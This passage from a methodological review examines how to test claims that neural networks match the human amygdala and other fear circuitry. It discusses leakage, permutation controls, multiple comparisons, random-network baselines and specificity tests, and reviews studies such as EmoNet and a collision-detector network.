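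These figures probably understate how much the trained models contribute. GPT2-XL has 1,600 numbers per layer, and a regression can't make full use of them with only a few hundred noisy data points. The baseline for the stories needs far fewer numbers. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the short and rather artificial texts.

In *Open review of Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues*, the neuroscientist Nastase (2025) agreed that shuffled splits had undermined the 2021 results, but worried that readers would use the finding to dismiss the whole field. He checked papers he knew, and most seemed to use contiguous splits or separate test stories. He also pointed to a study that found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in about 100 people, compared with five or ten in each of the disputed datasets. Many fMRI studies since 2016 have also controlled for simple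 properties such as word rate.

Nastase also objects that the researchers used only voxels that respond more to real sentences than to lists of made-up words. These voxels may be equally active for every sentence, which would leave little variation for a language model to predict and give simple baselines an advantage.

Nastase was reviewing a preprint called *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The published version has a milder title and says that many studies avoid these problems. Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets, but in most studies that used the three disputed datasets. Only one of the eight studies they found with shuffled splits clearly reported using them, so a reader often can't tell from a paper whether its score is affected.

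The exchange established that the 2021 findings do not hold in the data they were based on, though similar findings may still hold in larger datasets. Unfortunately, the disputed datasets are the more relevant comparison for a claim about fear, because a study that shows a few dozen short, frightening passages to ten people resembles them more than it resembles a study that records many hours of storytelling.

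*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, by the linguist Iñigo Parra, reports two other controls that support the match. To test whether scores were high only because both systems have so many dimensions, Parra reduced each person's roughly 200,000 voxels to 50 combined patterns. The scores of unmodified models stayed about the same. To test whether any trained transformer would match as well, Parra used three that were trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. They scored 0.03 or less, compared with 0.23 for the weakest text model.

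The protein networks are a useful control for sentence length, which they can presumably represent as well as a text model can, but not for leakage between neighbouring sentences. A text model represents two sentences about the same topic similarly, so it can score higher when one is in the training data and the other is in the test data. There is no reason to expect a protein network to represent them similarly. Parra divided 243 sentences from the disputed reading data into five parts, but doesn't state whether sentences from the same passage were kept in the same part.

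Parra also found that scores dropped by up to 0.4 when the models received no information about word positions. This could mean that the brain and the models both depend on word order. It could also mean that the regression had used the position signals as a measure of sentence length, since their average over a sentence changes with the number of words.

### Breaking the link between stimulus and brain

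All the controls so far target a suspected cause. A permutation test works without one. It relies on the same shuffling that Gröger and colleagues used to calibrate similarity scores, but turns the result into a p-value, the chance of a score at least this high if the two systems were unrelated. If B is the number of shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing) ÷ (B + 1).

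With 100 shuffles, three of which score at least as high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

If a researcher breaks the link by putting a recording's time points in random order, the result jumps about in a way that no real recording does. Two unrelated signals that both change slowly often have a sizeable correlation by chance, and it would easily exceed the correlations found with the shuffled data. Nastase recommends three methods that preserve the slow changes. One rotates the recording in time, for example by moving everything 90 seconds later and putting whatever runs past the end at the beginning. Another reorders long blocks, and the third randomises the timing of the signal's component waves while keeping their strengths.

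Researchers sometimes use noise as a control instead of shuffled brain data, which makes the test too easy to pass. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), which reconstructs sentences from magnetic recordings of the brain, uses both. Noise lacks the spatial and temporal structure of real recordings, so the second control assigns representations decoded from real recordings to the wrong words. Any advantage over that control has to come from evidence about the particular words.

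A shuffled control can show how much of a high score depends on the real pairing of sentences and brain responses. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained language models to arrange 627 sentences the way people's fMRI responses did. This raised the CKA score from about 0.10 to 0.34, against an estimated ceiling of 0.54. Models given the same training with shuffled brain responses or random noise reached as much as 0.31. The real pairing accounted for only 0.03 to 0.07 of the score, although this part was statistically reliable.

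Rahbar also gives a way to estimate the spurious score in advance. If researchers reduce the brain data for n sentences to k patterns, a shuffled copy of the data has a CKA score of about k/n with the original. This is 0.20 for Rahbar's 128 patterns and 627 sentences, and would be about 0.5 for a fear study with 30 patterns and 60 passages.

The same control is useful when researchers change a network to test a causal claim. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers trained one model to become worse at predicting brain activity and gave a second model the same training with the brain images in the wrong order. Any difference between the two models comes from the link with the brain, because both had the same kind of disruptive training.

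Controls can also be so strict that a failure is hard to interpret. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared language models with three sets of brain recordings and required each match to beat several controls. These included activations shifted in time, random numbers that change as slowly as the real activations, and activations with the layer labels swapped. A match also had to pass tests of its overall pattern, of what happened when Jia removed a candidate mechanism, and of its size relative to the agreement between brains. None of the 146 combined results passed.

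Jia checked that the tests can detect a match. A simulated signal passed all of them, and in one dataset brain activity from one session matched the pattern of activity from another. But in a second dataset, one person's brain activity did not match another's on the same kind of test, so a language model's failure there means little. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive correlation before the controls were applied, which left few apparent matches for the controls to explain. The study is better evidence that lenient criteria produce false positives than that language models and brains have nothing in common.

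### Searching until something matches

When there is no real match, a permutation test with a 5% threshold still finds one about once in every 20 tests, and comparisons between networks and brains involve many tests. Suppose a researcher compares all 48 layers of a network with 10 brain regions, using three measures of similarity. That makes 48 × 10 × 3 = 1,440 tests. If there were no real matches, about 72 tests would still be significant. If the researcher also tried three ways of combining a sentence's activations into one list of numbers, the expected number of false positives would rise to 216.

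The false positives would also look convincing because neighbouring layers have similar activations. A chance match at layer 30 would probably show up at layers 29 and 31 too, and the researcher could then report that the network's "amygdala-like" processing is concentrated in a band of middle layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a famous demonstration of this error in brain imaging. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time, which tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, found some in the salmon that appeared to respond.

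The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 1,440 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.000035, and a permutation test needs at least 28,799 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. A better option here is to extend the correction that Gröger and colleagues used for choosing a layer, by repeating the entire search in every shuffle and recording only the best of the 1,440 scores.

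Researchers can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Feghhi and colleagues did this when they checked whether the untrained GPT2-XL improved on sentence length and position in any voxels. It seemed to do so in 1.83% of voxels in one experiment and 1.33% in the other before the correction, but in none afterward.

A fair comparison also requires choosing the baseline's best score from as many options as the network's. Hadidi and colleagues used the best of GPT2-XL's 48 layers, so they tried 48 settings of their language-free model and used the best one.

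Researchers can also make the evidence look stronger by counting it more than once. In a separate part of Rahbar's study, which involved no brain data, 17 languages formed 272 ordered pairs. An apparent effect had a p-value of 0.0006 when Rahbar treated the pairs as independent, and 0.155 when the unit of analysis was the language. Researchers can make the same mistake in RSA by treating the 1,770 pairs formed from 60 passages as independent, or in fMRI by treating a thousand voxels from one person as if they came from different people.

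The best protection against spurious matches is to search less. A researcher could use one set of stories to choose the layer, the region and the measure, write the choice down, and then run a single test on new stories and new people.

### Plausible structure in random networks

False matches can also arise when researchers analyze the network, before they compare it with a brain. Researchers who claim that a model has something like a fear response usually start by finding a direction or feature for fear inside it. The methods they use can find sensible-looking structure in networks that have learned nothing.

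*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests this with BERT, an early language model. The researchers trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of the trained model and of 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

This is possible because the information is already in the words. A negative review contains words such as "dull" and "awful", and random layers scramble these words without erasing them, so a probe can learn to recognise the scrambled versions. BERT's advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, which suggests that it did learn something about sentiment. But researchers can conclude little from a probe's accuracy until they subtract what a random network achieves. The middle layers did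 pass this stricter test for grammatical categories such as noun and verb.

An "afraid" direction has the same weakness. Stories about frightened characters contain words such as "trembling" and "scream", so averaging activations over these stories would probably give a working direction in a random network too. If the amygdala responded to the same passages, that direction might even predict amygdala activity.

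A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a set of entries called features, which also need this check. Researchers often judge a feature by having a language model describe when the feature is active, then testing how well the description predicts its activity on other text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In many cases, features from networks with random weights scored about as well as features from trained ones, especially in the larger models.

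Heap and colleagues did find that a typical feature in random networks was active for only one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that is active only for the word "afraid" could therefore come from either kind of network, but one that is also active for "she heard the stairs creak and held her breath" is much less likely to appear without training.

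Even in a trained network, the features may depend heavily on the method used to find them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed or restricted at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability on an automated test, compared with 0.90 for the normal ones. When the researchers used the features to edit facts in the model's output, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but found only 7 to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones.

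These studies show that a fear feature found in a large model could be spurious even if it has a readable description and a good score, though they don't show that such features are spurious. To compare a model with the amygdala, a researcher should use the same stories to derive an "afraid" direction from the trained network and from each of several copies that keep its word representations but have random weights in the later layers. The trained network's direction must predict amygdala activity better than the copies' directions do, preferably on passages that describe danger without any of the usual words for fear.

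## Testing whether the match is to this circuit and not another

Suppose a network predicts the amygdala's activity, and the researchers have ruled out leakage, sentence length and chance. The fourth premise can still fail, because the amygdala responds not only to threats but also to rewards, faces, new things and anything else that stands out as important (called salience). Labuschagne, Dominguez and colleagues (2024), in *Specialization of amygdala subregions in emotion processing*, scanned 86 people as they matched emotional faces and, for comparison, shapes. Fearful, angry and happy faces all activated the amygdala more than shapes did. Neither the whole amygdala nor any of its four subregions responded significantly more to one emotion than to another. A network that only detected faces could match these responses.

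The amygdala's activity can fall as fear rises. *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* describes an experiment in which people in a scanner encountered a snake or a plant at three distances. Their fear grew as the snake got closer, and greater fear went with more activity in the brainstem's defence circuits but less in the amygdala. A network that tracked these people's fear perfectly would therefore have matched the brainstem and mismatched the amygdala.

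### Reasoning from an active region to fear

Imaging experiments usually show that a region is active when people are in some mental state. Reverse inference runs the other way, from an active region to the mental state. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, points out that this is logically invalid unless nothing else activates the region. It can still provide some evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

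P(fear, given activity) = P(activity, given fear) × P(fear) ÷ P(activity).

As a made-up example, suppose people are afraid in 20% of trials, and a region is active in 70% of those trials and 40% of the rest. Out of 1,000 trials, the region is active in 140 of the 200 with fear and 320 of the 800 without. Its activity therefore raises the probability of fear from 20% to 140/460, or about 30%. If the region were active in only 5% of the trials without fear, the probability would rise to 78%.

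Poldrack did the calculation for language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. A 20-millimetre cube around Broca's area, a frontal region often associated with speech, was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8% of the others. If the probability of language processing was initially 50%, activity there would raise it to 69%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, which statisticians conventionally call weak evidence. A 4-millimetre cube gave a factor of 4.5 and a 40-millimetre cube only 1.7, so smaller regions were more selective. These figures depend on which experiments researchers published and on the database's coarse categories.

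People often infer that an AI network has something like fear because it matches the amygdala and the amygdala produces fear. This is a reverse inference. In the made-up example, a network that copied the region's activity perfectly would be active mostly in trials without fear.

### Control regions

One test of specificity is to compare the network with other brain regions chosen in advance. For a spoken story, these could include the auditory cortex, the language network and the hippocampus. The hippocampus is a good choice because it lies next to the amygdala, so both are similarly hard to measure with a scanner.

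Researchers can't compare raw scores across brain regions because the regions can have different noise ceilings, the highest scores that noise in the data allows. Suppose a network's predictions correlate at 0.3 with the visual cortex and 0.1 with the amygdala, and the noise ceilings are 0.6 and 0.2. The network reaches half the ceiling in both, so it matches them equally well. Researchers also need to test the difference between two regions directly, because a significant score in the amygdala and a non-significant one in the hippocampus may differ by a trivial amount.

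Two regions can also get similar scores for different reasons. *Back to the Feature* used a language model's activations to predict electrode recordings from people listening to a spoken narrative. At first, the activations seemed to predict different cortical regions in much the same way. But when the researchers broke the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and let the regression use only a few of them, the features that predicted a temporal region differed from those that predicted a frontal one. In a fear study, the same method, with a random network as a control, could show whether the features that predict the amygdala concern danger.

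### Separating danger from excitement

Arousal, meaning how activated or calm a person feels, is probably the most serious alternative to threat as an explanation for a match. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* built models that predicted people's moment-to-moment arousal from how activity in different brain regions varied together, and the models also worked for other people watching other films. The same approach found no general signal for valence (pleasantness), but *Decoding of arousal and valence from fMRI data obtained during emotion inductions* decoded both from activity across much of the brain, including the brainstem.

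Control regions alone can't rule out arousal as the reason for a match. A network that tracks how exciting a story is might match the amygdala and the periaqueductal gray (PAG) in the midbrain better than it matches the auditory cortex, and so pass the test. Zhang, Gan and colleagues, in *A neurofunctional signature of affective arousal generalizes across valence domains*, found that arousal involves the PAG as well as prefrontal areas. They also used their arousal signature, a pattern of brain activity that predicts arousal, to make existing signatures of particular emotions more specific.

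Researchers can enter ratings of arousal, valence, salience and surprise into the same regression as the network's "afraid" reading, then check whether the reading still improves the prediction. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, for instance, examined valence, arousal and their interaction within subregions of the amygdala. But ratings are imperfect, and if the arousal ratings capture only part of people's arousal, the "afraid" reading can improve the prediction just by tracking the rest.

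A better solution is to choose stimuli that cross threat with its rival, so that each occurs with and without the other. The numbers in this table are invented responses of a brain region to four passages:

| | Exciting | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | A bear charges at a hiker: 0.9 | Carbon monoxide fills a house while a family sleeps: 0.3 |
| Safe | A striker scores in the last minute of a final: 0.7 | A woman waits for a bus: 0.1 |

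Across all four passages, the dangerous ones average 0.6 and the safe ones 0.4, while the exciting ones average 0.8 and the calm ones 0.2. This region mostly follows excitement, with a difference of 0.6 compared with 0.2 for danger. Researchers who tested only the bear and the bus would find a difference of 0.8 and might attribute it to danger.

Other passages could separate threat from surprise by describing an attack that the reader has long expected or a friend who turns up unannounced. A passage about a funeral could separate threat from unpleasantness. Salience is harder to separate because any serious threat is salient. A study can at best include harmless things that grab attention just as strongly.

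### Fear, anger, disgust and pain

A network might also match the amygdala because the network represents negative emotion in general. To check this, a researcher can derive directions for "angry", "disgusted" and "in pain" the same way as for "afraid", and see which of the four best predicts the brain data.

In *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear* (2021), Zhou, Zhao and colleagues showed 67 people 80 photographs of people, animals and scenes, and asked them to rate their fear after each one. They then fitted a regression to predict the ratings from activity across the whole brain. For people the regression had not been fitted to, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was between 0.56 and 0.59 in three groups. When the researchers used only activity in the amygdala, the correlation was between 0.25 and 0.32.

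To test specificity, they asked 120 other people to rate the same photographs online, with each person rating one quality. The pattern's average response to a photograph had these correlations with the average ratings:

| Rating | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fear | 0.77 |
| Arousal | 0.66 |
| Unpleasantness | 0.65 |
| Disgust | 0.64 |
| Anger | 0.63 |
| Sadness | 0.60 |

The correlation was highest for fear, and the difference between fear and arousal was statistically significant. But the other correlations were also high, because frightening photographs tend to be exciting and unpleasant as well. A team that had collected only arousal ratings could have published the same pattern as a signature of arousal.

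Zhou and colleagues also applied their pattern to experiments in which one cue predicted a shock and another didn't. It identified the shock cue 57% of the time for sounds and 62% for pictures, neither significantly better than guessing. A signature that other researchers had developed for learned threats identified it 93% of the time for pictures but didn't significantly predict people's fear ratings. This supports LeDoux's separation of subjective fear from the defensive circuit. However, the two signatures came from different experiments, and differences between viewing photographs and waiting for shocks could explain some of the result.

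A researcher can also test the match against neural signatures of related states. *A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty* reports a brain pattern that correlated at 0.57 with people's anxiety while they waited for a possible threat, but only at 0.23 with their fear while they viewed frightening pictures. Much of the fear in a story is about what might happen next, so this pattern could be a better one to compare with a language model's activity than Zhou and colleagues'.

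Pain is a useful comparison because it is unpleasant but not necessarily frightening. Čeko and colleagues (2022) cite earlier imaging studies that found shared responses to different unpleasant stimuli in parts of the prefrontal cortex, the midcingulate cortex and the insula. According to *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, the signature Čeko's group developed responds to painful heat and pressure, unpleasant photographs and unpleasant sounds, but not to pleasant stimuli. If a network's "afraid" direction matched this signature as well as it matched a fear signature, "unpleasant" would be a better name for the direction.

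"Fear" may be too broad a category. In *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation* (Wang, Kragel and Satpute, 2024), 21 people watched videos of about 20 seconds showing spiders, heights or social encounters. Northeastern University reports that each kind of situation engaged different brain areas. A match found with snakes and spiders might therefore not hold for heights, so researchers should test it on a kind of danger they left out of the original comparison.

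### Another person's brain as the standard

Researchers can check whether a specificity test is fair by seeing whether a second human brain passes it. They would predict activity in one person's amygdala from activity in another person's amygdala, and then from activity in that second person's visual cortex. If the visual cortex predicts it just as well, the data can't be used to detect a match specific to the amygdala, so no network could pass the test.

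Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, recommend that researchers always report a model's score together with how similar brains are to one another. A model passes their test if it resembles a brain as closely as another brain does.

This standard depends on how researchers line up the two brains. Most match them by anatomy, although the same function can be in slightly different places in different people. Michalke and Rieger (2025), in *Functional Inter-Subject Alignment Outperforms Anatomical Alignment on fMRI Data*, found that information transfers better between people when researchers match the brains by their responses instead. Poor alignment makes two brains look less similar, which lowers the standard a network has to meet. Scanner noise also lowers it, because a second person's recording is noisy and a network's activations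 are not. Höfling and colleagues also compared each person with the average of the other nine. Averaging removes much of the noise, and the resulting standard was substantially higher.

### How a region relates to other regions

In Höfling and colleagues' comparison of vision models, most brain regions had several models tied for first place. A model counted as tied if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, which the researchers calculated by repeatedly resampling the ten people. To separate the tied models, they introduced alignment pattern analysis, which tests whether a model resembles one region and also has that region's relations to the others. It works as follows:

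1. They took the scans of the ten people, each of whom had seen 1,000 short videos three times and another 102 videos ten times.
2. For each model and each of 19 visual regions, they found the layer whose RSA score with the region was highest on the 1,000 videos. They used the other 102 for the final scores.
3. They compared this layer with all 19 regions. The resulting list of 19 scores is the model's alignment pattern for the region.
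4. They made the same kind of list from brains, by comparing one person's activity in the region with all 19 regions of another person.
5. They correlated the model's list with the average list from people.

Each score in a list is a fraction of the score that two people reach with each other in that region.

The brain lists were consistent across people but differed between regions. One person's list for a region correlated with the average from other people at between 0.68 and 0.91, depending on the region. Höfling and colleagues also compared the lists with the density of nerve fibres between regions, using scans of 1,065 other people. The correlation was 0.82 for V1, the first visual area in the cortex, but only 0.06 for V4, a later one. It was above chance in six of the 19 regions, so physical wiring explains only some of the patterns.

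Models that had tied on a single region produced clearly different lists, and none matched the human lists as well as those lists matched one another. V-JEPA 2, a family of models trained on unlabeled videos, had the highest scores across the visual cortex, but its lists correlated poorly with the human ones for most regions. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to be at or near the top on both measures, far fewer candidates remained for most regions, and the V-JEPA models were ruled out for most regions.

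A good model of V1 should match later visual areas less well, because they respond to more complex things. A model that fits every area equally well may contain enough features to predict almost anything. The test therefore requires both a high score for V1 and the right pattern of scores across areas. The pattern isn't enough by itself, because a correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a model with low scores everywhere could still have the right pattern.

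### Applying the test to the defensive circuit

The table shows how the method could work for fear, with invented scores. Both networks match the amygdala equally well.

| Compared with | Another person's amygdala | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hypothalamus | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| PAG | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Visual cortex | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Auditory cortex | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

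Network A's list correlates perfectly with the human list, while Network B's correlation is −0.17. Network B matches the visual cortex better than the amygdala, and it hardly matches the rest of the defensive circuit. A real study would need more than five regions, because a correlation over five numbers can easily be high by chance.

Relations between regions may reveal more about fear than the amygdala's activity alone. In Labuschagne and colleagues' experiment, the amygdala was equally active for fearful, angry and happy faces. But its activity was more closely linked to that of a face-processing area for fearful faces than for happy ones, and to that of a frontal area for fearful faces than for angry ones. The participants were only looking at fearful faces, however, and may not have been afraid.

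Höfling and colleagues' version of the data can't be used for this test because it covers only the surface of the cortex and leaves out the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the PAG. These structures are small, which would make them hard to measure in new scans. Labuschagne and colleagues could estimate responses in four parts of the amygdala with 2-millimetre voxels, but the PAG is only a few millimetres thick. Researchers also usually blur their images to reduce noise, and Zhou and colleagues blurred theirs over 8 millimetres. This mixes the PAG's signal with that of the neighbouring superior colliculus.

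Such scans can still detect average effects. The PAG, for example, was among the areas that contributed to Zhou and colleagues' fear signature. An alignment pattern also requires the differences between responses to individual stimuli to recur from one person to the next. If they barely recur, dividing a network's score by the similarity between people makes the result unstable. If two people's PAGs have an RSA score of 0.02 with each other, two networks with raw scores of 0.01 and 0.03 would get 0.5 and 1.5 after the division, even though the difference between the raw scores could easily be noise.

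Fear can also affect the measurement by speeding up the heart, because each heartbeat slightly moves the brainstem and changes its fMRI signal. A network that predicts which passages frighten people could therefore predict the signal from the PAG through changes in pulse alone. Researchers can record the pulse and subtract its effect, but because the PAG helps control the heart, they would probably also subtract some of the response they were looking for.

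## Studies that compared networks with the amygdala and with human fear

Only a few studies have compared networks with the brain areas involved in fear. Most of them used vision networks and people viewing films or pictures. The studies of language models made less direct comparisons, either between the models' answers and brain scans or between the models' activations and scalp recordings.

### A vision network and the amygdala

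The most direct comparison is *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, by Grace Jang and Philip Kragel of Emory University. They used EmoNet, a version of AlexNet retrained to sort pictures of scenes into 20 emotion categories. The brain data came from 20 people who watched the romantic comedy *500 Days of Summer* in a scanner. Jang and Kragel ran every fifth frame of the film through EmoNet and recorded the activations of 4,096 units in a late layer. For each person, they fitted a regression that used these activations to predict activity in the roughly 250 voxels of the left and right amygdala. The regression reduced the units to 20 combinations to limit overfitting.

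The predictions for held-back parts of the film had an average correlation of 0.046 with the amygdala's activity. The correlation was 0.073 for the inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, and 0.217 for the early visual cortex. All three were reliably above zero, but a correlation of 0.046 accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in a voxel's activity. Some of the gap between the regions probably reflects noise, because the amygdala is harder to scan than the visual cortex, but it's impossible to tell how much without noise ceilings. The fourth premise requires EmoNet to match the amygdala better than it matches other areas, and these scores don't show that it does.

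The scores within the amygdala were also unexpected. Most sensory signals enter through the basolateral nuclei, but EmoNet predicted activity there no better than in the other three subregions on average. It did worst in the amygdalostriatal transition zone, where Mills and colleagues found that some neurons in mice stayed active throughout a 20-second tone paired with a shock. EmoNet processes each frame separately, so it would miss such a sustained response.

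Jang and Kragel next gave EmoNet pictures from two standard collections, which people had rated for pleasantness and arousal, and used the fitted regressions to predict how strongly each person's amygdala would respond. The predicted response rose with pleasantness and had no clear relationship with arousal. A simple threat detector would respond most to unpleasant pictures. When the researchers analysed unpleasant, neutral and pleasant pictures separately, the predicted response grew towards both extremes, so it was stronger for very unpleasant pictures than for mildly unpleasant ones. This looks more like a response to anything important than to danger.

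Even the link with pleasantness wasn't specific to the amygdala. The regressions for the visual cortex followed pleasantness about twice as strongly as those for the amygdala (a coefficient of 0.020 compared with 0.010), and also followed arousal. In the amygdala regressions, the amount of fine detail in a picture had a larger coefficient (0.025) than pleasantness did.

### Pictures designed to excite the amygdala

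The same study used the regressions to create new pictures. An image generator produced a picture, EmoNet processed it, and the regression predicted the response of one subregion of the amygdala. An algorithm then adjusted the picture repeatedly to raise the predicted response. The resulting images were abstract and differed between subregions. A classifier identified which of the four subregions a picture targeted with 70.4% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing.

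This could have been a quirk of EmoNet, so Jang and Kragel repeated the procedure after assigning the amygdala's voxels to four groups at random. The classifier's accuracy fell to 27.4%, and they concluded that the pictures reflect real differences within the amygdala.

However, the random groups are a weak control. Each contains voxels from all over the amygdala, so its average response is close to that of the whole structure. The algorithm therefore has nearly the same target for all four groups and will produce similar pictures whether or not the anatomical borders matter. A stricter control would divide the amygdala into four compact blocks that ignore those borders.

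The pictures were also tested only on the fitted regressions, not on people in a scanner. It would be much stronger evidence if a picture made for the basolateral nuclei excited those nuclei more than their neighbours in a real brain. Jang's (2026) dissertation, *An Exploration of Amygdala Function Using Sensory-Driven Optimized Images*, may include such a test, but even its abstract is under embargo until May 2028.

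### One film and twenty people

The third premise is also in doubt, because Jang and Kragel randomly divided the film's time points between training and test data. This risks the same leakage between neighbouring moments that inflated scores in language research. The amygdala's score is so low that even a little leakage could explain much of it. Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis that holds out whole scenes. The results for pleasantness are less vulnerable to this problem, since the rated pictures came from outside the film.

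Those results still depend on a single film. If its brightly lit scenes also had louder music, and the amygdala responded to the music, all 20 regressions would wrongly link the response to brightness. Scanning another 200 people would only make the error look more certain. Jang and Kragel acknowledge that the film may not have evoked much acute fear. A pattern for pleasantness also may not generalize to other films, since Ke, Song and colleagues' (2025) brain-connectivity models generalized only for arousal.

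The closest study to a replication comes from the same group. *Sensory encoding of emotion conveyed by the face and visual context* (Soderberg, Jang and Kragel, 2024) analysed two existing sets of brain scans, from 20 and 45 people. It compared a network that recognises emotion from facial expressions alone with one that uses the whole visual scene. In both datasets, the amygdala encoded the features of the scene. Facial expressions matched more robustly with the posterior superior temporal sulcus, an area further back in the temporal lobe. The match between a vision network and the amygdala therefore doesn't seem to be limited to one film, though it extends well beyond fear.

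Electrode recordings support a match between networks and the amygdala much more convincingly than fMRI does. In *An image-computable characterization of the non-conditioned linkage of visual drive and valence*, Peter, Kim and DiCarlo (2026) recorded from the amygdala of non-human primates looking at natural images. Many recording sites responded to some images more than others, and models of the visual cortex predicted these differences well. The models also predicted which images tended to excite sites that respond more to pleasant things and which tended to excite sites that respond more to unpleasant ones.

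These models describe the visual areas that send signals to the amygdala. They can predict the amygdala's activity because some of that activity follows its input. This supports the weakest version of the fight-or-flight claim, that a network carries some of the same information as the circuit. It doesn't show that the network processes that information in any way like the amygdala does.

*Emo-FilM* (Morgenroth, Moia and colleagues, 2025) makes a better test of the film results possible. It provides scans of 30 people who watched 14 short films, along with recordings of their heart rate, breathing and skin conductance. One film is a thriller about a girl who is alone in her apartment when the power fails, and then feels that someone else is there. Researchers could fit a regression on the other 13 films and test it on the thriller, which would prevent leakage between training and test data.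 They could also check whether the predicted amygdala activity follows the viewers' bodily responses. The ratings cover 50 aspects of emotion, but most come from only about four raters each, and the average agreement between raters was 0.38.

### A collision detector and the superior colliculus

EmoNet learned to label emotions, but a network that had learned a defensive task would be a closer counterpart of the circuit. Thieu and Kragel (2025), in *The human superior colliculus encodes looming- and object-related visual threat*, tested such a network against the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that responds to looming shapes. They scanned 37 people who watched 91 short videos of dogs, cats, frogs, spiders and food, some of which showed the object looming towards the viewer. They compared the scans with a small network trained to detect imminent collisions from patterns of motion,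 and with the standard AlexNet, which was trained to recognise objects.

The collision detector's predictions correlated with activity in the superior colliculus at 0.080, and AlexNet's at 0.120. After accounting for the other network, the collision detector still explained a little (0.027) and AlexNet explained much more (0.107). So the human superior colliculus seems to respond to what an object is as well as to whether it is approaching. Thieu and Kragel suggest that the information about objects may come from the cortex.

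Thieu and Kragel fitted their regressions to 36 people and tested them on the remaining one, which shows that the results carry over to new people. But everyone watched the same videos, so a regression could learn how the colliculus usually responds to each video and use the network's activations only to identify which video was playing. AlexNet might do better because its activations distinguish the videos better. Testing on new videos as well as new people would rule this out.

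The predicted activity was also related to how people felt about the videos, but not to fear in particular:

| Rating | Correlation with AlexNet's prediction | Correlation with the collision detector's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.224 | 0.116 |
| Valence | 0.238 | 0.100 |
| Arousal | 0.216 | 0.086 |

The collision detector has the largest correlation with fear, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. Still, this work comes closer than the EmoNet study to testing whether a network does the same job as the circuit, because detecting a collision is a specific job with an obvious use in defence, whereas sorting pictures into emotion categories is a task set by researchers. An earlier paper, *Visual looming is a primitive for human emotion* (Thieu, Ayzenberg and colleagues, 2024), reports that looming representations also predict defensive blinking in infants.

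### Fearful and unafraid people looking at the same pictures

In all of these studies, frightening stimuli look different from harmless ones. A network could therefore match the brain's response to a spider's legs without resembling its response to danger at all. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction between the prefrontal and visual cortices supports subjective fear*, avoided this problem by comparing different people's responses to the same pictures.

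They recruited 30 people who reported high fear of some animals and 30 who reported no high fear of any. In the scanner, both groups saw 2,700 pictures of 30 kinds of animal, such as snakes, cockroaches, rabbits and giraffes, for about a second each. Each person had also rated their fear of each kind from 0 to 5, and the researchers call these 30 ratings a fear profile. One person might give spiders a 5 and snakes a 1, and another might do the reverse.

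The analysis had three steps:

1. For each fearful person, the researchers trained a decoder, a regression that predicts the person's fear ratings from activity in their own visual cortex.
2. They then tried to predict the same person's ratings from the visual cortex of each of the 30 unafraid people, who had seen the same pictures.
3. They compared the accuracy of the two.

The decoders worked in the fearful people, but activity in the occipital cortex explained only about 7% of the variation in the ratings, and activity in the fusiform gyrus explained 3%. They worked about equally well in the unafraid people, so a decoder could use activity in the visual cortex of someone who doesn't mind cockroaches to predict how much another person fears them.

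The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups were equal. Depending on the region, the data were 1.7 to 5 times as likely if the groups were equal as if they differed, which is modest evidence. The result still held when the researchers excluded unafraid people whose milder ratings resembled those of the fearful person, and when they balanced the number of men and women.

In the occipital cortex and the fusiform gyrus, the decoders did better with the real ratings than with ratings that the researchers had shuffled between species. Decoders that only recognised each species and looked up its rating would have done equally well with both. The difference suggests that the animals a person fears tend to look alike. Someone who fears spiders may also fear cockroaches and beetles, which have similar legs and shells.

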